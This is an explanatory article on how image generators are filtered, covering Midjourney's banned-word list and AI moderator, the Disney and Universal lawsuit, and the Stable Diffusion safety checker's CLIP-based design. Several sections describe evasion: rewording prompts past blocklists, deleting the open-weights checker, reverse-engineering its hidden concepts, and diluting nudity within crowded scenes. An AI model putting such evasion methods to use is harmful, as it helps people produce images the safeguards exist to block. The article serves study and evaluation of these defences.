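# Safety layers around image generators: banned words, prompt rewriting and removable checkers

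## Where limits can be placed in an image generator

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 brought such models to a wide public in 2022 and 2023. The companies that run the large commercial services forbid some of the pictures their models could draw. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the content policies of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. All three ban hateful, violent and sexual images, but only OpenAI explicitly bans political ones.

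A written policy stops nobody by itself. Developers enforce it with software, most of it outside the generator. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper that proposes a different kind of protection, gives the most common defences in deployed systems as classifiers on the prompt and checkers on the finished image. (A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allowed" and "forbidden".)

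### One request, from text to picture

When someone types a request for a lighthouse in a storm, a component called the text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual of a widely used image-generation library, the generator then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the embedding, until a clean picture remains. What it can draw depends on its weights, the parameters it learned by training on a large collection of pictures.

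*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of OpenAI's DALL-E systems, identifies four places for filters in the chain from prompt to image. Three are for filters that work on the text, either as words or as an embedding, and the fourth comes after the image is generated. A filter in any of the three text positions can refuse the request or trigger a change to it.

The fastest limit is a blocklist, which refuses any prompt containing a listed word or name. Midjourney's banned words are an example. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a test suite for these filters, Jin, Weng and colleagues found that a blocklist takes about a millisecond per prompt. But because it only matches strings of letters, it lets paraphrases through and blocks innocent uses of listed words. A prompt filter is a classifier or language model that judges the request as a whole. The small classifiers that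 Jin and colleagues timed took 17 to 31 milliseconds, and a full language model, Llama-Guard-3, took 1.4 seconds.

A language model at this point can rewrite a prompt as well as refuse it, and the generator then works from the rewritten version. DALL-E 3 has such a stage, which OpenAI calls prompt transformation. It was added partly because longer descriptions produce better pictures, but it can also remove what the policy forbids. Villa and colleagues note that language models' output is partly random, so the same request may pass once and fail the next time.

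Developers can also put the limit into the generator's weights, most simply by removing forbidden pictures from the training data, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which argues for external protection, objects that this kind of retraining is expensive, may leave some harmful content behind and can make the generator worse. Others edit the weights after training to erase a single concept, with uneven results. *Disciplined Diffusion* cites a model that researchers had trained to forget churches, which stopped drawing steeples but still drew recognisable church buildings. The same paper warns that heavier erasure often makes a model worse at drawing unrelated, harmless things.

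The last place for a limit is an image filter, a classifier that checks the finished picture and can withhold it. Stable Diffusion shipped with one, called the safety checker. Its input is only the picture, so harmless wording in the prompt does not help a forbidden image get past it. Some other image filters also use the prompt.

Jin and colleagues describe a system as a prompt filter C_p, a generator D and an image filter C_i. Each filter returns 1 for "pass" and 0 for "block". The user sees an image for a prompt p only if both filters pass, meaning C_p(p) = 1 and C_i(D(p)) = 1.

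Newer systems have changed the middle of the chain, but limits can still be placed at the same points. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its language model GPT-4o (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). Users can now also upload a picture and ask for changes to it, so forbidden content can enter through pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards in its September 2026 model. Classifiers first screen harmful material out of the training data. A language model then checks each request and can refuse it before the image model receives anything. A separate monitoring model checks all text and pictures that go into the image model, and checks the output before the user sees it.

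### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

Several of these filters compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from a common origin. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

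Suppose a company forbids pictures of bloody fights, and its filter uses embeddings with two numbers each (real ones have hundreds). The phrase "a bloody fight" has the embedding (5, 12), and a request for a street brawl has (3, 4). The products add up to 5×3 + 12×4 = 63, and the arrows have lengths 13 and 5, so the similarity is 63 / (13×5), or about 0.97.

| Request | Embedding | Similarity to "a bloody fight" |
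| --- | --- | --- |
| A street brawl | (3, 4) | 0.97 |
| A poster for a boxing match | (4, 3) | 0.86 |
| A bowl of fruit | (2, 0) | 0.38 |

If the company sets the threshold at 0.9, the filter blocks the brawl but allows the boxing poster. At 0.8 it blocks both, so a boxing club cannot make its poster. The filter can block a request that contains no listed words, which makes it useful but also leads to its mistakes.

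Comparing a text with a picture requires embeddings of both in one shared space, which CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, produces. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained its two encoders, one for images and one for texts, together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step uses a batch of N pictures and their N texts, which gives N × N possible pairs, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The encoders first scale every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity (*Generative Models*, 2026).

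Anyone can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing descriptions. To sort dogs from cats, one embeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and checks which embedding is closer to the picture's. With a description of forbidden content and a threshold for similarity, the same procedure becomes an image filter. Stable Diffusion's safety checker works on this principle. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into embeddings.

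Such a filter depends heavily on the descriptions its author picks. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post introducing the model, says that the model's classifiers are sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error. It also reports a test in which OpenAI gave CLIP race labels plus a few degrading ones such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put people aged 20 or under into the degrading categories about 32.3% of the time. When the researchers added the label "child" without changing the model, the share fell to about 8.7%.

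### Catch rate and false-block rate

A filter's catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of forbidden requests or images that it stops. Its false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of permitted ones that it stops. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

Jin and colleagues tested twelve prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts written by real users and 5,750 forbidden prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to act as a filter, caught 90.8% of the forbidden prompts and blocked 54.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service, a ready-made classifier for developers, caught 43.8% of the forbidden prompts and blocked 0.14% of the harmless ones. Which is better depends on how the harm from a missed picture compares with the harm from annoying a customer, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

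When forbidden requests are rare, a filter with a low false-block rate can still block more harmless requests than forbidden ones. If a million requests include 1,000 forbidden ones, a filter with a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 1% stops 900 forbidden requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven harmless requests for every forbidden one. Even much lower rates matter at the scale of these services. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), OpenAI counts about 4 billion new images a week, so one wrong block for every thousand images would mean about 4 million wrong blocks a week.

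Adding a second filter catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. If a prompt filter and an image filter each miss 20% of forbidden requests and wrongly block 5% of legitimate ones, together they miss only 4% but wrongly block nearly 10%, assuming their errors are independent. That assumption may be roughly right for ordinary users, but it is too optimistic for someone who searches for a request that gets past both filters.

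Developers' own figures often describe the whole stack, so readers have to work out what each layer contributes. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. For the larger of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The filters' true catch rate could be lower than the 95% obtained by dividing 21.9 by the sum of 21.9 and 1.09, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures anyway. The results also varied by subject. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual images and 10.4% came out harmless, whereas 87.7% of the hate prompts came out harmless without a block. OpenAI wrote every prompt in the test to break the rules, so the results don't show how often the safeguards block acceptable requests.

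### Who runs the software

Everything so far applies only if every part of the system runs, which depends on whose computer it runs on. A hosted service runs on the provider's machines, so the user sends a request, gets back a picture or a refusal, and cannot alter anything in between. With open weights, the user downloads the generator's parameters and runs them on their own computer. The Stable Diffusion page in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the text encoder, the generator and the safety checker as separate components of one pipeline, and a person who runs the pipeline can change them.

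A filter can fail through evasion or removal. Evasion means getting forbidden content while the filter is running, for instance with a request that it misclassifies. Removal means running the generator with the filter switched off or deleted. Users of a hosted service can only evade the filter. Open weights allow both, though few people will bother to evade a filter they can delete.

Alibaba's Qwen image editor is available as a hosted service and as a model that can be run locally. Yang and colleagues paired 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions each and sent all 5,940 combinations to the hosted version and to a local copy of the same underlying model. The hosted version blocked 6.8% and the local copy blocked none. The researchers inferred that a content filter caused the hosted blocks, which appeared as unexplained platform errors. The inference is a good one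 because the errors affected 11.8% of requests with unsafe pictures and only 1.7% of those with safe ones. The researchers recorded whether each system returned a picture but did not check what it showed, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether filtered training data had made the local copy bad at drawing forbidden things.

A provider that hosts its image generator controls the filters, so it can fix a weak one for all users at once. It can also watch for repeated attempts at misuse. OpenAI, for example, reviews flagged conversations for signs of biological misuse and sometimes suspends the accounts. Outsiders, however, can test a hosted service only by sending requests and studying the replies. Villa and colleagues complain that this secrecy keeps security researchers from giving developers useful criticism.

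### Four questions for every layer

A single score cannot rank these layers, because they fail in different ways. Comparing them takes four questions:

1. What does the layer cover?
2. How does it fare against someone who is trying to get round it?
3. How much legitimate use does it block?
4. Can the user remove it?

A high overall refusal rate can hide gaps in coverage. Yang and colleagues also tested two hosted models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini. When the instruction itself was harmful, Google's model refused 87.1% of the time and OpenAI's 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve brightness, the rates dropped to 24.2% and 22.4%. Sexual pictures were the exception. Both models were much stricter with unsafe ones than with safe ones, which the researchers attribute to the long history of nudity classifiers.

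A prompt that passes a filter may still fail to produce the image the attacker wanted. Jin and colleagues count an evasion attempt as successful only if it passes the prompt filter, makes the generator draw something forbidden, passes the image filter, and yields a picture that is both harmful and a fair match for the original request. Studies that skip the last condition will report higher success rates, since they count pictures that the attacker did not want.

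The measured rate of blocked legitimate requests depends just as much on the test material. On safe pictures with risky themes, such as violence, Google's system blocked about 11% of harmless edits and OpenAI's blocked 7%. On 200 everyday photographs with no such theme, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. People who work with sensitive subjects, such as war historians, will get far more refusals than the average suggests.

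How easily a limit can be removed depends on where it is placed. Anyone running a local copy of the generator can leave out its image filter, however accurate the filter is. A limit trained into the weights is part of the download, and undoing it takes further training.

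## What users and reporters found about Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney offers its image generator only as a hosted service. In its early days, users typed prompts into the chat application Discord, and Midjourney restricted those prompts mainly with a blocklist. Outsiders could not read the list, so most of what they know about it comes from people who tried words and recorded what happened.

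### What a refusal looked like

The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, published in April 2023, describes a reporter's request for a Matisse-style picture of the pills used in a medication abortion. Midjourney rejected the prompt with a message saying that the word "abortion" was banned and that users could lose access for getting around the filter. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also refused, but its message mentioned only a possible breach of the content policy.

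Midjourney's message identified the banned word, which helped innocent users rephrase their prompts and helped others work out what was on the list. DALL-E 2's message did not identify the word, so both groups had to guess.

Midjourney also sometimes locked users out for a limited time after they entered a banned word, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). A year later, journalists testing the service for the Associated Press article *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* got the warning "Banned Prompt Detected" on their first attempt and "You have triggered an abuse alert" on their second.

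### Mapping a secret list

Techdirt reported in 2023 that Holz would not make the list of banned words public. PetaPixel wrote that Midjourney's guidelines page listed them, but that is hard to reconcile with Holz's refusal and with users compiling a shared list of their own. Tokenized HQ's blog post *Are you looking for a list of banned words in Midjourney?* included the users' list, with a warning that Midjourney kept changing the real one.

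Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, found the best-known banned words after trying to make a fun picture of a placenta for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Midjourney refused the prompt. Rockwell tried other words and sent her findings to MIT Technology Review, which reported in February 2023 that Midjourney also banned "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" and "vulva". It accepted "liver" and "kidney".

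The Intercept's reporter then found that Midjourney also refused "condom" and "IUD", a contraceptive device placed in the womb. It drew antique stethoscopes on request but refused "speculum", the instrument doctors use to examine the cervix.

Midjourney accepted "kidney", so its list must have singled out reproduction rather than anatomy in general. Seven of the nine terms in the February findings, counting "placenta", concern female anatomy or pregnancy. "Sperm" and "urethra" show that the ban reached further than that. The people who chose the words to test already suspected a pattern, so the proportion across the whole list could have been different.

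### A stopgap, and the case against it

Holz told MIT Technology Review that the ban was a temporary measure to stop people from making violent or sexual images while the company "improves things on the AI side". He said Midjourney's moderators watched how people used words and what images came out, and changed the list from time to time.

Cases where the filter failed give this defence some support. Rockwell and The Intercept's reporter each got a medical request past it by slightly changing the wording. Midjourney returned nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment, including an image of a woman screaming on an examination table. So the generator did have a fault, and the word ban kept many users from seeing it.

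Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, thought that companies should repair the generator instead. They could decide which training pictures are sexualised, then either remove them all or make the numbers of men and women equal. They could also make similar corrections partway through training. Both are slow and expensive, so in Howe's account the companies take the cheapest route: "They lock down the prompts." He told The Intercept that this wrongly blocks many prompts, wrongly allows many others, and makes scientific discussion of reproduction practically impossible with the tool. Howe gave no error rates, but Jin and colleagues' later tests of a blocklist found both kinds of error.

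Cleaning the training data has drawbacks too. OpenAI had tried it with an earlier version of DALL-E 2, and the model then drew women less often. OpenAI hypothesised that pictures of women were more likely to look sexualised, so the cleaning removed more of them. Howe called that filtering ham-fisted. His proposal to equalise the numbers might avoid the problem, but he did not present a test of it.

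Renee Bracey Sherman, who directs We Testify, a nonprofit for people who have had abortions, worried that such bans cut poor people and women of colour off from information they need. Few people look up medical facts with an image generator, so the loss was probably smaller than she feared. But the bans did affect legitimate users, such as health educators and reporters who needed an illustration. Her criticism and Howe's did not depend on Midjourney intending to harm women's health, and Howe said the developers were not censoring it deliberately.

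### Names and arrests

Midjourney also applied word bans to politics. *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, a republished version of a March 2023 article by the Washington Post reporters Stanley-Becker and Harwell, reported that users could make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin but not of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The rule dated from 2022, and Xi was the only world leader it covered, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). "We just want to minimize drama," Holz wrote in a Discord chat, adding that political satire could endanger people in China who used the service. Techdirt interpreted the ban more harshly, as a way to keep Midjourney viable in China.

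Midjourney blocked Xi's name to keep him out of all pictures, even flattering ones, whereas it blocked anatomical terms because of what the generator might draw in response.

Fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest, made with Midjourney, spread in March 2023. Midjourney responded by adding "arrest" to a list of forbidden words that varied by country, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web*. Users could still describe the same scene in other words. Midjourney also could not keep adding words, because each ban blocked harmless uses of the word too.

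Boucher, a blogger who called himself a "massive user & mostly fan" of Midjourney, had run into the filter only a handful of times and found most of the bans silly. The banned words included "butt" and "bathing". He argued that a filter wasn't really filtering anything if changing a word or phrase was enough to get past it.

### The AI moderator

Midjourney changed its method in May 2023, alongside version 5.1 of its generator. The new system, as The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* explains, reads words in context and works in two steps:

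1. A quick model scans every prompt and raises an alert if it finds a violation.
2. If the user objects, a more powerful and more expensive model reviews the decision.

Midjourney capped objections at 25 a day because of the cost of the second step, but successful objections did not count towards the cap. The company hoped to give users "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

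The appeal step lowers the false-block rate but cannot raise the catch rate. Nobody appeals when the first model wrongly lets a prompt through, so the stronger model never sees that prompt. The step may lower the catch rate slightly if the stronger model sometimes accepts an appeal it should reject. The design is still sensible for a company whose complaints came mostly from people with innocent prompts.

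Users could not easily tell which system had refused their prompts. On 5 April 2023, many variations of a prompt for a violent courtroom scene with Trump worked in Midjourney. When Boucher (2023) repeated the prompt on 8 July, Midjourney refused it with a "banned prompt" warning that he found unclear and imprecise.

Names also remained a problem during the 2024 US presidential campaign. In March, Holz told users at an online event that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit", and he called the measure temporary. "I don't really care about political speech," he said at the same event, a remark Nover also reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Associated Press journalists then asked for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands on a beach. The request contained nothing violent or sexual, and a moderator able to read context had no obvious reason to object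 to it, so Midjourney had probably told the system to refuse the two candidates' names, or something close to that.

### What Midjourney runs in 2026

Under its *Community Guidelines* as of June 2026, Midjourney automatically blocks some text and image inputs, but an input that gets through is not necessarily allowed. The rules prohibit gore, nudity, harassment of real people and images for political campaigns. Users who break them may get a warning, a time-out or a ban. The automatic-blocking clause was still in place on 11 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks company policies.

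The guidelines do not explain whether a classifier, a language model or a leftover word list makes the decision. The help pages of niji・journey, a related service for anime-style pictures, refer to an "AI Moderator". The common reasons for rejection in niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?* include hints of gore or sexual abuse, terms that might infringe the rights of well-known copyright holders, and asking for a picture to leave out clothes. The rule about clothes depends on how the words are used, since a harmless prompt can mention a shirt.

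Mistaken blocks still happen. In a help article on making videos, updated in June 2026, Midjourney warns users of its external-image tools that they will "likely encounter friction" and that the filters may stop seemingly innocent prompts. Midjourney does not charge for blocked jobs. The automatic blocks described in the guidelines apply to what users put in. If a finished image is accidentally unsuitable, Midjourney asks users to delete or report it.

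A 2025 study of 7.4 million Midjourney prompts at Victoria University of Wellington found that users still got sexualised requests past the filters by changing the wording, Moriarty reported in *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes*.

### The filters as evidence in court

The film studios Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California on 11 June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that any subscriber can get a high-quality picture of Darth Vader or the Minions by asking for one. The studios argue that Midjourney "could easily" prevent this, since it already has technical measures against violence and nudity. They propose that it refuse prompts asking for their characters and screen the finished images. They say that other AI services have adopted such measures and that Midjourney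 ignored their request to do the same.

*The Media Empire Strikes Back*, an analysis by the law firm Sterne Kessler, describes the evidence the studios use to argue that Midjourney controls what its users make. They cite the AI Moderator's rejection message and Midjourney's own statement that it can block some text automatically. Control matters because under US copyright law a business can be liable for its customers' infringement if it had the power to stop them and profited from the infringement. The studios cite Midjourney's subscriptions as evidence of profit.

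Midjourney had already refused Xi's name, and later those of Biden and Trump, so refusing "Darth Vader" would hardly have been a technical challenge. The claim that Midjourney could "easily" have blocked such requests is harder to accept. A list of names would miss a user who describes a character without naming it, just as the ban on "arrest" missed other descriptions of the same scene. Screening the pictures would help, but the filter would have to recognise a very large number of characters and distinguish copies from loose resemblances. These measures would probably have stopped the simple requests in the complaint, but not all of the others.

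Warner Bros. made nearly the same argument in its own suit that September, Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025).

Midjourney answered the first suit in August 2025. Its main defence was that US law permits the training of AI models as fair use, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025). According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), it also argued that users, not the tool, are responsible for any infringement, and pointed out that dozens of its subscribers had Disney and Universal email addresses. The argument about users does not dispute that Midjourney could filter characters.

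Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* concludes that Midjourney's moderation "backfired" because the studios could use it against the company. If courts agree, a developer that filters nudity takes on some legal risk for everything it leaves unfiltered, and its opponents would have less to cite if it had no filters. That would be a bad incentive, although a developer with no filters would also face legal trouble over the resulting harm.

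The cases are now proceeding together in the Central District of California, as Olshan's *The Future of Copyrights and AI* notes. On 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Atkins (2026), in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. In the latest reported step, Midjourney filed a motion for judgment in July. It argues that a service provider is not contributorily liable merely because some users exploit the service to infringe, and that the studios do not allege that it actively encouraged those users, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). If the court accepts this, the mere ability to filter characters will probably count for less.

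### Why trials give no catch rate

Under the June order, Disney also does not have to disclose the prompts that failed to produce its characters, according to Tushnet (2026) in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. The pictures in the complaint can therefore show that Midjourney drew Darth Vader, but not what share of Disney's attempts succeeded.

The trials by users and reporters have the same gap. When Midjourney's message named "abortion", it proved that the word was banned that day, but Boucher's courtroom prompt shows that users couldn't assume the same for the following month. Once the message said only "banned prompt", users could no longer tell from a single refusal which word or idea had caused it. A request that gets through proves that the filter misses some things, but not how much it misses.

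Measuring a catch rate would require testing a large, fixed set of forbidden prompts, which Midjourney's rules make difficult for outsiders. With rare exceptions, the company offers no API. It also prohibits automated use and limits each person to one account. A researcher typing in thousands of forbidden prompts by hand would probably lose that account before finishing.

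## What the code of the Stable Diffusion safety checker shows

Midjourney's filter runs on the company's own servers, so outsiders had to infer its rules from refusals. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022, along with the code of its safety checker. Anyone can therefore see how the filter calculates whether to block a finished image. The developers withheld only the list of blocked subjects.

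Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone on 22 August. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, October 2022), a study that reverse-engineered the filter, reports that the checker was added three days before the public release. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, called it an "AI-based Safety Classifier" included with the software by default. The company said users could readily adjust its parameters and asked the community for ideas on improving it.

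### From picture to verdict

The checker runs after the generator has finished. A change that Esser, in *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, made to the original Stable Diffusion code sends each finished picture to the checker and saves whatever picture comes back. The checker works in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The checker measures the cosine similarity between that embedding and three fixed embeddings that stand for children. The code calls them "special care" concepts. Each has its own threshold, and a similarity above the threshold counts as a match.
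3. The checker measures the similarity between the picture and 17 more fixed embeddings, which stand for forbidden subjects. Each of these also has its own threshold. If the picture matched any special care concept, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01.
4. If the picture's similarity to even one of the 17 exceeds the threshold, the checker replaces the picture with a black one.

The 20 fixed embeddings come from CLIP's text encoder. Someone chose a short phrase for each concept, ran it through the encoder and stored the resulting numbers.

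Let x be the picture's embedding. The forbidden concepts have embeddings c_1 to c_17 and thresholds t_1 to t_17, and the special care concepts have embeddings s_1 to s_3 and thresholds u_1 to u_3.

- a = 0.01 if cos(x, s_j) > u_j for at least one j; otherwise a = 0.
- The checker blocks the picture if cos(x, c_i) > t_i − a for at least one i.

Rando and colleagues describe the rule correctly in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix swaps the two values of *a*. Hugging Face's (2023) openly licensed version of the code rounds each score to three decimal places, so a similarity that exceeds its threshold by less than 0.0005 does not count.

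The thresholds for the 17 concepts run from 0.18 to 0.22, far below the 0.9 in the boxing-poster example, which compared texts with texts. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found a gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings. Because of that gap, even a picture and a fitting caption have a low similarity.

The special care rule matters only for pictures close to a threshold. Suppose someone asks for a picture of a swimming lesson, once with children and once with adults. The similarities below are invented, but the thresholds are typical of the real ones.

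| | Children's lesson | Adults' lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to a child concept (threshold 0.20) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Reduction a | 0.01 | 0 |
| Similarity to a nudity concept | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Threshold for the nudity concept | 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Verdict | Blocked | Shown |

The two pictures are equally close to the nudity concept, but the checker blacks out only the children's lesson. Most people would accept that mistake, since losing a picture of a swimming lesson does very little harm compared with generating a sexual image of a child. But lowering the threshold by 0.01 is a modest tightening for the worst material a generator can produce, because thresholds differ by up to 0.04 between concepts.

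The code also contains a setting that makes the whole filter stricter. According to the comment beside it, quoted in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022), a higher value strengthens the filter "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". The setting starts at zero, and a match with a child concept resets it to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01. A developer who raised the setting to 0.03 would therefore lower the thresholds by 0.03 for ordinary pictures but by only 0.01 for pictures that resemble children, which is the opposite of what the special care rule is for.

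### Recovering the hidden concepts

The developers published the 17 concepts only as embeddings, so the code shows how the checker makes comparisons but not which phrases it uses. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by guessing. They collected candidate words from lists of common English words, obscenities, body parts and large Reddit forums, and ran each one through CLIP's text encoder. A similarity of 1 with a stored embedding meant they had found the phrase.

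The researchers first had to find out which version of CLIP the checker used, because the developers had not documented it. They learned that it was ViT-L/14 from proposed code changes that nobody had merged. One pass through the words then took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar.

The method recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. For the other two, the best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored embeddings. It also recovered two of the three special care phrases exactly and came close to the third. After the paper appeared, the researchers learned that LAION, the organisation whose dataset supplied Stable Diffusion's training pictures, had a plain list of the phrases in an unlinked repository. The list confirmed the exact matches and filled in the missing phrases. The guess with a similarity of 0.93 was about a naked person, but the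 real phrase was about a naked child.

All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity. Some name things a picture can show, such as "nude", and others are labels that people attach to adult material, such as "nsfw" (not safe for work), "18+" and "uncensored". None covers violence, gore, hatred or self-harm. Rando and colleagues asked for violent pictures, some of which involved children, and the checker stopped none of them. The checker also places no limit on pictures of real people, which both Midjourney and OpenAI restricted in some way.

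Stability AI's announcement said the classifier would remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". A company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could easily have taken this to include gore.

### One embedding for a whole scene

The checker's first step weakens it even against nudity. Rando and colleagues found that it blocked many plain requests for sexual pictures but did worse when the forbidden content was one detail of an otherwise ordinary scene. One such request got past the filter around 50% of the time. The researchers do not say how many attempts they made, so the figure is rough.

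CLIP compresses a whole picture into a single embedding, which leads to an effect called dilution. In a crowded scene, the forbidden part contributes only a share of that embedding, and the rest of the scene moves the embedding away from the forbidden concept.

Kang and colleagues analyse an idealised CLIP in which every object has its own embedding, and show that the embedding of a picture with two objects must be the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled back to length 1. If the same holds for n equally prominent objects whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, the picture's similarity to each object is 1/√n, which is 1 for a single object, 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. Real pictures don't fit these assumptions exactly, and their similarities to texts are much lower to begin with, but each further object still tends to lower the similarity to the one the checker is meant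 to detect, while the checker's thresholds stay the same.

An object's position in the picture also affects how well CLIP recognizes it. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models of the CLIP family on photographs of a small object and a piece of furniture. Each model had to pick the right description from four: the object, the furniture, both, or a wrong answer. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder that the checker uses, was right 94.2% of the time when the object was on top of the furniture, near the middle of the picture, and 76.7% of the time when it was beside or underneath. This was the smallest drop among the 17 models, so a different CLIP model would probably not have helped.

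Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the last stage of the encoder. Its representations of individual patches still contained information about the object at the edge of the picture, but much of that information disappeared when the encoder pooled the patches into one embedding. The checker's code uses only this pooled embedding. The test objects were harmless things such as dogs and pots, so the study does not show how often the checker misses nudity at the edge of a picture. The results do make dilution look more like a general property of CLIP than a quirk of one prompt.

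Rando and colleagues suggest several repairs. A developer could cut the picture into parts and check each one, retrain CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or add a prompt filter in front of the generator. Checking each part would, like any added filter, also block more harmless pictures. Chew and colleagues tried drawing red boxes around the objects that a detection program had found. This helped several models greatly, but it did not improve ViT-L/14's accuracy on off-centre objects and lowered its accuracy on centred ones to 87.6%. OpenAI later changed the training of its own image filter to address the same weakness.

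A larger test of the Stable Diffusion checker used pictures from *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public contest in which volunteers looked for and submitted prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Other people judged the pictures, and the researchers measured what share the checker caught.

| Share of all pictures | Checker passed it | Checker flagged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
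| People judged it safe | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| People judged it unsafe | 42.3% | 28.2% |

The checker caught 40% of the unsafe pictures. The researchers say it mainly detects sexual content and will miss violence and stereotypes. That probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because a perfect filter for sexual content alone should have caught clearly more than 40%. At least two judges marked 805 pictures as sexual, 259 as violent and far fewer as biased or hateful. A combination of closed-source image classifiers, run on the same collection, caught 99.5% of the unsafe sexual pictures and 58.8% of the unsafe violent ones.

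### Harmless pictures that came back black

The checker also flagged about 4.4% of the contest pictures that people judged safe (1.3 of every 29.5). Contestants had submitted these pictures as harmful before other people cleared them, so many must have been borderline. The false-block rate for ordinary pictures could be quite different.

Most of what is known about the checker's false blocks comes from single cases. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear at a pool, each from a different random starting point. The checker blocked 8 of them, although the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they put Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" in the same scene. Every blocked picture they show had matched the concept "nsfw", and some had also matched "uncensored" and "18+". None of these three phrases describes anything visible. CLIP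 learned their meaning from the pictures that appeared beside them on the internet, and apparently some of those associations involve Trump. A match with any of the 17 concepts turns the picture black, so one badly placed concept is enough to cause a false block.

Boykis, who works in machine learning, ran into the same problem when she tried to generate a picture of dolphins for a blog post. She got a black square and a warning that the software had detected potential "NSFW content", with a suggestion to try another prompt or another random seed, the number that sets the starting noise. She could not tell which concept the picture had matched, because the program reported only that there had been a match, even though the code calculates a separate score for each concept. Rando and colleagues published a tool that displays the matched concepts for any picture. They report that an artist's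 abstract images matched both a nudity concept and a special care concept.

When an innocent request returns a black picture, the checker may still have worked correctly. An interview in the conference magazine CVPR Daily with researchers who had studied the generator mentions that a plain request for an Asian woman might be blocked. The training data may explain why. For each of 50 countries, Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, retrieved the 100 training pictures closest to a caption made of the country's name and the word "body". For Japan, more than 90% of them were explicit, against an average of 22%. The generator learned from these pictures and often drew nudity that nobody had asked for. In such cases the checker is right to block the picture, and the user gets nothing because of a fault in the generator. Midjourney's ban on anatomical words covered up a similar fault.

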